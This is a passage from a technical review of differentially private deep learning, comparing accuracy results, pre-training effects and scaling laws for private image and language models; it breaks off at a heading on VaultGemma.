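0.9 × (newest noisy gradient) + 0.2 × (last filtered gradient) − 0.1 × (the one before)

This filter is light and removes only about 15% of the noise variance. Its three weights add up to 1, as in any running average, so over a long run every draw of noise eventually enters the sum in full. With plain DP-SGD, the filter would therefore hardly change the total noise that accumulates in the model's weights.

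Much of the benefit probably comes from how the filter interacts with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Privacy noise inflates that size by the same amount for every weight. When the noise is much larger than the gradients, Adam therefore divides every step by nearly the same number and loses its advantage over plain SGD. An earlier correction subtracts the full known variance of the noise, which is too much after filtering. FIBER subtracts only the 85% of the variance that remains.

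On CIFAR-10, Dm and colleagues trained a small convolutional network of about 1.2 million weights at δ = 6.8 × 10⁻⁶. Its average accuracy over five runs was 66.7% at ε = 0.5, 70.7% at ε = 1, 74.0% at ε = 2, 75.8% at ε = 4 and 80.3% at ε = 8. These results are about 14 points above those of De and colleagues at ε = 1 and about a point below them at ε = 8. On CIFAR-100, a Wide ResNet reached 36.3% at ε = 1 and 47.5% at ε = 8, compared with previous best results of 14.1% and 40.6%.

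There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Dm and colleagues chose the settings for CIFAR and MNIST on the test set, with 100 trials for each method, dataset and budget. A separate table gives 76.8% at ε = 8 for an 80-epoch run with the same network. Their MNIST accuracy stays near 93% at every ε, below the 95% that Abadi and colleagues reached at ε = 2 with a simple network in 2016. The ablations don't isolate the source of the gain. Without the Adam correction, the new filter beat DiSK by 5.6 points at ε = 0.5 but lost to it by 1.7 points at ε = 8. Dm and colleagues left a test of the second gradient computation to future work.

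The guarantee is also slightly ambiguous. Dm and colleagues draw fixed-size batches and say only that neighbouring datasets differ in one example. If that means replacing an example instead of adding or removing one, the noise has to be larger. However, they use the simplest conversion from Rényi differential privacy, which overstates ε.

### Protecting the images but not the labels

The highest CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 1 comes with a weaker guarantee, because the method treats the labels as public and aims to protect only the images. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.96% at ε = 1 and 88.61% at ε = 8, with δ = 10⁻⁵. These results use a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs with batches of 250. The same network reaches 92.35% without privacy.

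A classifier turns its scores into a list of probabilities, one per class. Rao and colleagues replace this list p with a random one from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. They compute the training error from the random list and the true label. The distribution's parameters are r·p + α, with α fixed at 3 and r as large as the privacy budget allows. When r is small compared with α, the random list depends only weakly on the image. Rao and colleagues prove that, on average, replacing the list changes the length of the gradient with respect to the scores but not its direction. They do not clip gradients or add noise to them.

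Public labels are a strong assumption for medical data, where the label is often the diagnosis. Rao and colleagues suggest that diagnoses may already be available through public health registries, but that won't hold for most hospital datasets.

A more basic problem is that the proof treats everything after the random list as further processing of data already made private, which would not weaken the privacy guarantee. But computing the gradient of the weights requires the image again. In a single-layer network, the gradient for each class is the image multiplied by one number. If training lasted one step with one image in the batch, the change in the weights for each class would be a scaled copy of that image, with no noise to hide it. Bigger batches and deeper networks mix the images together, but the method does not limit how much of any one image remains.

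Batch normalisation adds to the problem because it lets one image change the probabilities of every other image in the batch. Rao and colleagues use it in at least their experiment on skin images, and their analysis doesn't account for this effect. The stated ε is therefore proven only for the random lists, not for the trained network, so the 82.96% can't be compared with the DP-SGD results above.

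### ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues reached 6.9% accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 at ε = 13.2. Some of their longer runs did better, but later papers usually compare against this result. The table lists the main results since then, all from models trained from random initial weights.

| Network | ε | δ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 2022 | 13.2 | 10⁻⁶ | 6.9% |
| NF-ResNet-50, 2022 | 8 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 32.4% |
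| NF-ResNet-50, 2023 | 8 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 39.2% |
| ViT-small with FIBER, 2026 | 8 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | no privacy | | about 76% |

The 32.4% is from De and colleagues. Their NF-ResNet-50 is a version of the standard 50-layer network that standardises the weights instead of normalising the internal values. Trained without privacy, it matches the ordinary ResNet-50. They used batches of 16,384 and four altered copies of each image, and had enough computing power for only a small search over training settings, with a single random seed. The correct class was among the network's top five guesses for 55.8% of the test images.

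Sander and colleagues repeated that run and got 30.2%, which shows how much results can differ between two implementations of the same recipe. They reached 39.2% with the same type of network, using settings from their small-batch search and a shorter schedule with larger batches.

Dm and colleagues used ViT-small, a transformer that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. DiSK reached 36.9% with the same network and ε. Dm and colleagues tested several random seeds on the smaller datasets but not on ImageNet, so their 44.8% there probably comes from one run. The gap to DiSK is still much larger than the normal variation between such runs.

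The ImageNet result may also be improvable. Dm and colleagues tried only runs of 120 or 160 epochs with batches of 5,000 or 10,000 images, on a single GPU for up to 15 days. The formula for μ gives σ of about 1 for the longest of these runs with the larger batch. In that range, increasing the batch size greatly reduces the noise for the same ε, and Sander and colleagues used batches of 32,768 with σ = 2.5. Even so, the best private network is more than 30 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one, at a privacy budget that most specialists consider loose.

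### Medical images

Mokhtari and colleagues trained private classifiers from scratch on CheXpert, using five of the X-ray findings and δ = 10⁻⁶, and on EyePACS, using δ = 10⁻⁵. They report the area under the curve (AUC) as a percentage. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen image with a condition a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 50.

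| Dataset and method | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, ScatterNet and small network | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| CheXpert, ScatterNet and linear classifier | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.9 |
| CheXpert, random-process features and linear classifier | 76.8 | 77.2 | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| CheXpert, Wide ResNet from scratch | 76.9 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| EyePACS, ScatterNet and small network | 63.7 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
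| EyePACS, ScatterNet and linear classifier | 59.8 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 69.7 |
| EyePACS, random-process features and linear classifier | 61.6 | 63.3 | 64.0 | 67.7 |
| EyePACS, Wide ResNet from scratch | 55.5 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |

On CheXpert, reducing ε from 8 to 1 lowers every method's score by less than two points. At ε = 8, the classifiers on fixed features score within about a point of their non-private versions, so the features limit them more than the noise does. Only the Wide ResNet has much to gain from learning its own features. It scores 87.3 without privacy but loses almost nine points at ε = 8, which leaves it no better than the ScatterNet classifiers. Adding the techniques of De and colleagues to the small network on ScatterNet features raised its score at ε = 3 from 79.2 to 82.2.

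Scores are much lower on EyePACS, where the Wide ResNet is not far above guessing at any ε. Privacy can't be the main cause, because the same network reaches only 62.0 without it. Published non-private classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet score about 95 on this task. EyePACS has only about 35,000 images, and the early signs of the disease are tiny spots on the retina that a network can easily miss once the photographs are shrunk.

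The 20-epoch schedule may also hold these scores down. With batches of 1,024, it lasts fewer than 700 steps on EyePACS, and Mokhtari and colleagues tuned only the clipping bound. At ε = 8, the formula for μ gives σ ≈ 0.75 for a run of this length and σ ≈ 1.1 for one four times as long. Because quadrupling the steps raises σ by only about half, longer runs would probably beat these results.

Rescaling was the only technique that clearly helped on EyePACS. At ε = 3, it raised the score of the small network on ScatterNet features from 57.1 to 66.4, while weight standardisation did not help. Features from random processes, which improved results so much on CIFAR-10, came last on CheXpert. On EyePACS they beat ScatterNet features when both were used with a linear classifier, but the small network on ScatterNet features scored higher than both.

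Accuracy can be misleading on data like these. For DermaMNIST, a set of 7,007 small training images of skin lesions, Rao and colleagues quote results by Tang and coauthors for a nine-layer residual network trained with DP-SGD. It reached 68.3% accuracy at ε = 1 and 72.6% at ε = 7.42, against 76.2% without privacy. About two-thirds of the images show ordinary moles, so a classifier that always answered "mole" would be right about 67% of the time, which is only about one percentage point below the private network's accuracy at ε = 1.

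## Accuracy after pre-training on public data

Pre-training on public data recovers most of the accuracy that private training loses on everyday photographs. At ε = 8, the best private ImageNet classifier trained from scratch reaches 44.8%, while one that starts from a network trained on billions of other photographs reaches 88.5%. Researchers disagree about how much of that accuracy comes from the private data and whether the resulting model should be called private.

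### Why fine-tuning is easier

The trainer first trains the network on data treated as non-sensitive, without clipping or noise. The network's last layer produces scores for the public classes, so the trainer replaces it with a new layer for the private classes. The trainer then uses DP-SGD on the private data to train the new layer alone, the whole network, or a small share of the weights. Only this stage uses the privacy budget, because pre-training does not use the private data.

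Training only the last layer greatly reduces the noise. The 28-layer Wide ResNet that De and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 has about 36 million weights, but a new last layer for ten classes has only about 6,400, so the noise vector is about 75 times shorter. A pre-trained network also classifies many examples correctly after a few steps, and the gradients of those examples become short, so clipping distorts them less. The run also needs fewer steps. The best ImageNet fine-tuning run by De and colleagues took 1,000 steps, compared with 71,589 for their run from scratch.

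The number of weights matters less than the quality of the features. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, training every layer reached 94.8% accuracy and training only the last layer reached 93.1%, even though training more weights adds more noise. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class, training only the last layer was more accurate at ε = 1 (70.3% against 67.4%), but training every layer was more accurate at ε = 8 (81.8% against 77.6%).

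### The two-phase argument

Better features from pre-training also help non-private training, but much less. When Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 to describe table entries, pre-training raised the BLEU score by 3.7 points without privacy and by 38.9 points at ε = 8. To explain the difference, Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues (*Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?*, 2023) proposed that training has two phases. The network first has to find a good basin, a bowl-shaped region of the loss surface, and then descend to the bottom of it. Near a random start, the gradient toward the right basin is weak, so privacy noise can easily send the network into a worse one. Descending inside a basin is close to a convex problem, which DP-SGD handles well.

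They proved that such a problem exists. Its loss has the form

loss = ℓ₁(θ₁) + p · s(θ₁) · ℓ₂(θ₂)

where θ₁ has p⁴ coordinates and θ₂ has p. The switch s is 0 outside the good basin and 1 inside it, so θ₂ matters only once θ₁ is roughly right. Minimising each part amounts to estimating averages from the data. With n records, the error is about 1/n without privacy. At ε = 1 it is about D/n² + 1/n, where D is the number of averages. The table gives the resulting errors, leaving out constants.

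| Data available | Error in the first part | Error in the second part, weighted by p |
|---|---|---|
| p public records | 1/p | 1 |
| p² private records at ε = 1 | 1 | 1/p |

Neither dataset can solve the problem alone. Pre-training on the public records finds the basin, and private fine-tuning then brings the total error to about 1/p. A second theorem covers public data that differ from the private data. If the public records contain no information about the second part, they cannot solve the problem alone, however many there are, but pre-training on them still finds the right basin.

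Ganesh and colleagues prefer to interpret their theorem to mean that a little public data greatly reduces the need for private data. Despite the paper's title, the theorem doesn't show that public data are indispensable. They note that a sufficiently large private dataset would be enough on its own, as would p² public records from the same source. They also constructed the loss function themselves, so whether real networks behave this way is an empirical question.

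Their experiments support the hypothesis, though not conclusively. They treated 2,000 CIFAR-10 images as public and the other 58,000 as private, then split 200 epochs of public training, running some before private training and the rest after. Accuracy was highest when all 200 came before, although going beyond about 100 there added little. In another test, they reduced the noise in either the first or the last epoch of a private run. At ε = 8, accuracy was 54.0% with less noise in the first epoch and 52.0% with less noise in the last. At ε = 1 the difference was 0.4 points, about the size of the error bars.

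They also trained speech recognisers on LibriSpeech, a collection of English recordings. At ε = 9.8, a network pre-trained on a tenth of the recordings and then fine-tuned privately ended up in the same basin of the loss surface as one trained without privacy on all of them. A network trained privately from scratch ended up about 2.6 times as far away, across a region of higher loss. But they mapped the loss on only one plane through the three networks, using 128 examples. The network trained from scratch had also taken 20,000 noisy steps, compared with 1,000 for the fine-tuned one, so noise alone would have moved it further.

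### Results on everyday photographs

De and colleagues pre-trained networks on ImageNet for the CIFAR datasets. For ImageNet and Places-365, they pre-trained on JFT, Google's internal collection of labelled web images. Leonard Berrada and several of the same researchers later used larger networks in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. The table combines both sets of results.

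| Private dataset | Pre-training data | Network | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Wide ResNet | 94.7% | 96.7% | |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Wide ResNet | 70.3% | 81.8% | |
| ImageNet | JFT, 4 billion images | NFNet-F3 | 84.4% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| ImageNet | JFT, 4 billion images | NFNet-F7+ | 86.8% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| Places-365 | JFT, 300 million images | NF-ResNet-50 | | 55.1% | 57.0% |
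| Places-365 | JFT, 4 billion images | NFNet-F3 | | 58.2% | 60.8% |
| Places-365 | ImageNet-21k, 14 million images | NFNet-F3 | | 56.6% | |

Privacy lowers accuracy by only one to three points in every row that has a non-private comparison. Stricter budgets lower it only a little more. The NFNet-F3 still reached 83.8% on ImageNet at ε = 0.5 and 77.6% at ε = 0.1. Accuracy on Places-365 is 55%, mostly because scenes are hard to tell apart. The best non-private result at the time was only 60.7%.

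De and colleagues trained only the last layer in their ImageNet runs, so the private images affected only how the network combined visual features it had already learned from JFT.

Pre-training can undermine the privacy guarantee if the public data contains copies of the private images, as it did in the first version of these experiments. JFT contains copies of ImageNet photographs, and De and colleagues had removed those that matched ImageNet's validation set but not those that matched its training set. A network can memorise a private image during non-private pre-training, whatever the ε of the fine-tuning. The researchers repeated the experiments after removing exact and near duplicates of images from both ImageNet and Places-365. Several results improved, which they attributed to the filter also removing low-quality pictures. So the duplicates had not inflated the headline accuracies,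 but the original guarantee had not covered the duplicated images.

De and colleagues found that a stronger pre-trained model always improved accuracy after private fine-tuning, whether the gain came from a larger network or more public data. A larger transformer soon reached 83.0% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 1, more than their Wide ResNet reached at ε = 8. Comparisons between private methods are therefore of little use unless the methods start from the same pre-trained network.

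### Whether the private data teach the network anything

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argued in *Position* that such benchmarks mostly measure progress in non-private learning. All ten CIFAR-10 classes also appear in ImageNet, so fine-tuning an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10 mainly teaches it to recognise familiar objects in smaller pictures. ImageNet and JFT are both collections of web photographs, but the "private" dataset, ImageNet, is the more accessible one because any researcher can download it, while JFT is proprietary.

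Zero-shot classification tests this argument. CLIP and similar networks train on web images paired with captions, and learn to give an image and its caption similar representations. To classify a new image, the network compares it with a short text naming each class. This method uses no training images from the private dataset, so ε = 0.

One such network, OpenCLIP's ViT-G/14, was trained on two billion captioned web images and reaches 80.1% on ImageNet zero-shot, compared with 77.6% from private fine-tuning at ε = 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues cite another network that reaches 85.7%, about the same as the NFNet-F3 at ε = 2. The best result from private fine-tuning at ε = 8 is about three points higher. These networks differ in size and pre-training data, and some ImageNet pictures may be among the captioned images. Still, more than a million private labels seem to add at most a few points of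 accuracy.

CLIP reaches 96.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.7% for private fine-tuning at ε = 8. Mokhtari and colleagues report a zero-shot accuracy of 99.75% for ViT-G/14, but this is probably an AUC. Their tables list almost identical figures for other CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with a number near 94.6 in brackets that looks like the accuracy.

High accuracy on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that private learning works. The evidence is stronger when a network can't do the task without private data. Tramèr and colleagues expected this to be the case for sensitive data, and cited a network that did very well on web photographs but got only 59.6% on microscope images of lymph-node tissue, where guessing gives 50%. They left open how well private fine-tuning would do on such data.

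### Medical images

Zero-shot classification is little better than guessing on the two medical benchmarks. Mokhtari and colleagues report that ViT-G/14 has an AUC of 50.7 on the retinal photographs of EyePACS and 59.1 on the chest X-rays of CheXpert, while guessing gives 50 on both. Any further improvement has to come from the private images. All scores in the next table are AUCs, not accuracies.

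| Starting point | EyePACS, ε = 1 | EyePACS, ε = 8 | CheXpert, ε = 1 | CheXpert, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, random weights | 55.5 | 57.7 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
| Small network on ScatterNet features | 63.7 | 67.4 | 78.2 | 79.7 |
| Wide ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet, last layer trained | 67.7 | 69.1 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Wide ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet, all layers trained | 69.3 | 80.8 | 78.5 | 82.6 |
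| ViT-G/14 pre-trained on web images, small network trained on top | 65.5 | 72.3 | 80.6 | 82.3 |
| NFNet-F0 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | | | 86.3 | 89.2 |

On EyePACS, a dataset of retinal images, pre-training on ImageNet raises the Wide ResNet's score from 57.7 to 80.8 at ε = 8. This comparison overstates the benefit of pre-training, because a small network on hand-designed features reaches 67.4 without any public data. The remaining gain of about 13 points is still large, given that ImageNet photographs look nothing like retinal images.

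The EyePACS result also shows that a network can learn new features from private data. Training only the last layer privately gives 69.1, and the same frozen features reach only 73.2 without privacy. Training all the layers privately gives 80.8, so the network must have adapted its features to retinal images despite the noise. This gain requires a fairly loose privacy budget, since at ε = 1 training all the layers adds less than two points.

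Pre-training helped less on CheXpert in the same study. Frozen ImageNet features did worse than ScatterNet features, and training every layer added only three points over the best result without public data at ε = 8. At ε = 3, none of the study's pre-trained networks beat its best small network on ScatterNet features, which scored 82.2.

The scores in the last row of the table, from Berrada and colleagues, are much higher. Their network scored 89.2 at ε = 8 and 90.0 without privacy. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,000 chest X-rays, it scored 79.5 at ε = 8 and 81.1 without privacy. Tramèr and colleagues accepted these results as evidence that public pre-training can transfer to specialised data, but pointed out that the study had no baseline trained from scratch. The other rows of the table are only a rough baseline, because the two groups used different networks and training procedures.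 Mokhtari and colleagues trained for only 20 epochs, which probably lowered the scores of their pre-trained networks as well.

If the long-tail argument is right, small groups of patients should lose the most accuracy when training is private. Berrada and colleagues tested this on MIMIC-CXR over 20 runs, comparing groups defined by age, sex and race. The gap between each group's AUC and the overall AUC was about as large at ε = 8 as without privacy, even for small groups. This is reassuring about demographic groups but gives little evidence about rare diseases, which can occur in any of them. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* cautions that a uniformly poor model also has small gaps, so studies should report the worst group's score as well.

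### When the private data are distant or scarce

Pre-training can help even when the public data alone are not enough to solve the private task. Thaker and Wu (2023), in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, chose three tasks on which both zero-shot classification and private training from scratch gave unusably weak results. Public features improved accuracy by up to 67% over private training from scratch. They attribute this to the fact that the two datasets can share a small set of useful features even though their labels have nothing in common. The private data are then needed only to learn how those features relate to the labels, which takes far fewer examples than learning the features.

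EyePACS fits this account, and so does Cassava, a small set of plant-disease photographs that Rehn and colleagues describe as far from ImageNet-21k. Their smaller pre-trained network still reached 81.4% accuracy on Cassava at ε = 8.

Pre-training should stop helping when the public and private datasets differ too much. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) analyses a simple network pre-trained on one set of artificial features and privately fine-tuned on the same features rotated by an angle. The error after fine-tuning grows with the angle, and at large enough angles pre-training can do worse than starting from scratch. None of the image datasets above clearly reaches that point. CheXpert comes close, since frozen ImageNet features scored lower on it than a Wide ResNet trained from scratch.

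Scarce data are a more common problem. *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification* (2023) fine-tuned the last layer of a transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k on a benchmark with 1,000 training images per dataset.

| Dataset | Classes | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 102 | 13.7% | 93.5% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 7.0% | 49.9% | 77.6% |
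| SUN397 | 397 | 3.5% | 24.0% | 51.0% |
| SVHN | 10 | 23.3% | 35.3% | 43.1% |

With about ten images per class, CIFAR-100 accuracy at ε = 1 is 7.0%, compared with the 70.3% that De and colleagues reached with 500 per class and a different network. Even with strong features, differential privacy limits how much a few similar examples can move the weights. The task is easier when the features already separate the classes well, which probably explains the high score on flowers at ε = 8, since ImageNet-21k contains many kinds of flower. SVHN's house numbers are hard to classify with frozen photographic features even without privacy, so noise accounts for only part of the low score on that dataset.

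### What private fine-tuning does and does not promise

The privacy guarantee fully covers the fine-tuning data, however the network was pre-trained. Berrada and colleagues illustrate the guarantee at ε = 8 with an attacker who knows that exactly one of several equally likely candidates was in the training set. If there are at least 18 candidates, the attacker can't pick the right one more than half the time.

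Differentially private fine-tuning gives no protection to people in the pre-training data. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with Peter W., a real person whose phone number GPT-2 had memorised from a document on the web. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. The model could still correctly complete "The phone number of Peter W. is". The company's claim would be true of the messages, but Peter W. would have good reason to call it misleading.

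People often don't intend their material on the web to be used for pre-training, or even know that it is there. GPT-2's training data included a log of a political chat whose participants probably didn't know it had been recorded. ImageNet contains photographs of children and nudity, and the owners of several large web datasets have withdrawn them because of their contents. Tramèr and colleagues worry that leaks from models described as "private" could damage public trust in differential privacy where it does protect everyone, as in a census.

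Berrada and colleagues reply that this is not a major limitation, since non-sensitive public data are widely available and needn't resemble the private data. Their results partly support this, because the network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k scored only 1.6 points lower on Places-365 than the one pre-trained on JFT. But ImageNet-21k is also a collection of web photographs, so using it instead of JFT reduces the amount of uncurated data but doesn't settle the question of consent.

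In medicine, the most useful pre-training data may be the hardest to call public. The 2026 study of chest X-ray classifiers found that the kind of images used for pre-training mattered more than the training objective, but it also says that treating patients' radiographs as public is difficult to defend. One solution it suggests is that developers of open medical models also pre-train them with differential privacy and state the guarantee. Hospitals could then fine-tune the models privately, so patients in both the pre-training and fine-tuning data would have a guarantee. The models would again have to learn features from noisy gradients, but with far more data.

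Large pre-trained networks can also move the privacy risk from the people in the training data to the people who use the model. The NFNet-F7+ has 947 million weights, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that users who can't run such a model themselves must send their data to someone who can. This matters little for a hospital with its own servers, but a lot for a phone keyboard that learns from private messages. A smaller, less accurate model that runs on the phone may protect the keyboard's users better.

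## Accuracy when the private dataset is very large

For a given ε, the noise in each averaged gradient can shrink as the private dataset grows, so a large enough dataset could in principle replace public pre-training. Tramèr and Boneh tested this in 2020 with about half a million small images. Researchers have since trained privately on hundreds of millions of web images and on trillions of tokens (words and word fragments). The resulting models perform much better than those trained privately on small datasets, but still much worse than models trained without privacy.

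### Hundreds of millions of web images

Most web images have no reliable labels, so the network has to learn from the images alone. DP-SGD also requires that the error on one image doesn't depend on any other image, which rules out CLIP's training because it compares each image with the captions of the others in the batch. *ViP* (Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a masked autoencoder, a network that sees a quarter of an image's patches and learns to fill in the rest. It was trained first without privacy on about a million computer-generated textures, then with DP-SGD at ε = 8 on 233 million images from LAION-400M, a public collection of links to captioned web images.

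To test the learned features, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on top of it, known as a linear probe, to recognise the ImageNet classes. They added no noise when training the classifier, so ε covers the web images but not ImageNet. The probe reached 55.7% accuracy, compared with 49.8% for the network that had seen only textures. The private ImageNet networks of De and colleagues and of Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles scored 45.3% and 49.0% on the same test, so training on textures alone had already produced features as good as theirs.

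Yu and colleagues also varied the amount of data and the batch size at ε = 8. The three runs on 233 million images used the same amount of computation, so the runs with larger batches took fewer steps.

| Private images | Batch size B | σ | σ/B, in millionths | ImageNet probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (textures only) | | | | 49.8% |
| 2 million | 98,304 | 2.50 | 25 | 52.6% |
| 23 million | 98,304 | 0.66 | 6.7 | 53.7% |
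| 233 million | 98,304 | 0.48 | 4.9 | 55.7% |
| 233 million | 32,768 | 0.45 | 14 | 53.0% |
| 233 million | 8,192 | 0.41 | 50 | 43.9% |

The first tenfold increase in data cut the noise by almost three-quarters, but the second cut it by only about a quarter, because σ falls slowly once it is below 1. A hundred times more data therefore raised probe accuracy by only 3.1 points. With the smallest batch, private training left the network worse than it started, even with all 233 million images.

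Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*, changed both the task and the batch size. Their network, DP-Cap, learns to predict an image's caption word by word. Because a caption summarises what matters in the picture, the network can ignore details such as the background, which a masked autoencoder has to reconstruct. They again pretrained on synthetic textures, then trained with ε = 8 on 233 million web images, this time with captions, after removing near-duplicates and blurring faces. Training ran for 5,708 steps (about 32 epochs) with batches of 1.3 million, which made σ/B almost nine times smaller than in ViP.

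Probe accuracy was 63.4% with a network the same size as ViP's and 65.8% with a larger one. When trained on the same images, ViP's method reached 56.5% and a masked autoencoder without privacy reached 62.5%, so changing the task and the batch size more than offset the accuracy lost to noise. The same captioning network reached 77.5% when trained without privacy.

The linear probe makes the private network look better than it is, because the probe's classifier is trained on more than a million labelled ImageNet images. With only ten labelled images per class, DP-Cap reached 31.8% accuracy and its non-private counterpart 57.9%. Zero-shot accuracy was 7.8% for DP-Cap and 25.2% for the non-private model.

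Dataset size also had a large effect in the ten-image test. When the researchers cut both the dataset and the batch size to a tenth, accuracy at ε = 8 fell from 31.8% to 13.3%. Lowering ε from 8 to 1 on the full dataset reduced accuracy less, to 19.9%.

Very large private datasets have not removed the need to pretrain on synthetic textures first. Without this pretraining, DP-Cap's probe accuracy was up to 24 points lower. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned ViP privately on ImageNet at ε = 8 and reached 50.3% accuracy, compared with 48.9% when they started from a model pretrained only on the textures. Training on 233 million web images therefore added only 1.4 points. Both results beat the 39.2% that Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles had reached from random weights.

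At constant σ/B, ImageNet classifiers became less accurate as batches grew, while DP-Cap's captioning loss followed the same curve at every batch size tested. Sander and colleagues list the reason for this difference as an open problem. It matters because training can make full use of a huge dataset when huge batches don't hurt performance.

### Predicting the loss of private language models

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training, so developers can plan an expensive run from cheaper ones. A widely used rule for language models trained without differential privacy is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, Ryan McKenna and colleagues at Google worked out how this changes when training is private.

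They trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights. They tested 18 values of σ/B, from 2⁻⁶ down to 2⁻²³, and also trained without noise. All runs used batches of only 1,024 sequences with very little noise to simulate much larger batches at the same σ/B, as Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles did in their small-batch searches.

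McKenna and colleagues recorded the loss every 100 steps for up to 128,000 steps, smoothed the curves and interpolated between them. This gave the loss as a function of the model size M, the number of steps T and σ/B. They found the best configuration for a given ε, dataset and amount of computation as follows.

1. List the combinations of model size, batch size and steps that cost the same. A run costs about 6·M·B·S·T arithmetic operations, where S is the number of tokens in a sequence, here 512.
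2. Use a privacy accountant to find σ/B for each combination.
3. Look up the predicted loss for each one and choose the lowest.

With 10²² operations, the usual rule of 20 training tokens per weight gives a model of about 9 billion weights, but the best private model had about 100 million and processed roughly 170,000 tokens per weight. For ε between 1 and 10, the best private models were typically 10 to 50 times smaller than the usual rule suggests. Spending computation on a larger batch reduces the noise in every weight, whereas spending it on a larger model adds more weights that receive noise.

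Following the scaling law for non-private training can waste most of the computation. With 10 million training sequences and 10¹⁹ operations, McKenna and colleagues tried a model with 335 million weights and batches of 1,295, close to what that law recommends. It did badly at most values of ε. The best private configuration matched the best of their three baselines with a fifth of the operations.

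Even very weak privacy changes the best configuration. At ε = 1000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best number of tokens per weight behaved more as it did at ε = 1 than as it did without privacy. It kept rising with available computation instead of staying near 20. One reason is that the noise multiplier σ falls slowly as ε grows. In a small GPT-2 experiment in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, σ = 1.0 gave ε = 6 and σ = 0.1 gave ε = 1,311, so raising ε about 200-fold reduced the noise only tenfold.

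### Why data, privacy and computation have to grow together

When a language model is trained without privacy, adding computation lowers its loss over a huge range of compute budgets. For differentially private training, McKenna and colleagues found a point beyond which more computation brings little or no benefit. This point depends on ε and on the number of training sequences N.

The accounting explains why. As the section on batch size showed, once σ is well above 2, larger batches stop reducing σ/B, which settles at about √T/(μN). Further computation can then only go into more steps, which raise this minimum, or into more weights. Lowering the minimum takes more data or a larger μ, which means a larger ε.

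The table gives the configurations at which more computation stops helping, for δ = 10⁻⁸. The loss measures how badly the model predicts hidden tokens. A loss of 1.66 corresponds to choosing among about 5 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 5.89 to choosing among about 360. The last column is TB/N.

| Sequences N | ε | Operations | Loss | Weights | Steps T | Batch size B | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
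| 1 million | 1 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 5.89 | 4.6 million | 2,500 | 8,200 | 21 |
| 1 million | 4 | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.62 | 19 million | 6,500 | 23,000 | 150 |
| 1 million | 64 | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.82 | 49 million | 12,000 | 190,000 | 2,300 |
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.73 | 17 million | 9,600 | 78,000 | 75 |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.81 | 49 million | 11,000 | 220,000 | 240 |
| 10 million | 64 | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.66 | 330 million | 49,000 | 880,000 | 4,300 |
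| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 2.26 | 130 million | 58,000 | 220,000 | 130 |
| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.66 | 330 million | 49,000 | 880,000 | 430 |

Ten times as much data has about the same effect as a sixteenfold increase in ε. One million sequences at ε = 64 and 10 million at ε = 4 lead to nearly the same loss and the same model size, as do 10 million at ε = 64 and 100 million at ε = 4. This is because the floor depends on the product μN. At δ = 10⁻⁸, raising ε from 4 to 64 raises μ from about 0.7 to 7, which increases μN as much as ten times the data would.

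More data also needs a larger batch to be useful, as the ViP experiments showed. If N and B both grow tenfold, the sampling rate and σ stay the same, so σ/B falls to a tenth. If only N grows, σ/B falls by much less. McKenna and colleagues similarly found that increasing ε, data or batch size alone brings diminishing returns, while increasing the batch size together with either of the others keeps reducing the noise at a steady rate.

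At ε = 4, the best runs take 150 to 430 epochs, the same range as the best private runs on CIFAR-10, whereas ordinary language-model training often makes about one pass over its data. These epoch counts are less certain than the rest of the table because the predictions assume that a model learns as much from repeated text as from new text. The trial runs did not test this, since they stopped just short of one full pass. McKenna and colleagues suggest reading N as a number of people, each with an endless supply of writing, which avoids the problem but describes few real datasets.

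### VaultGemma

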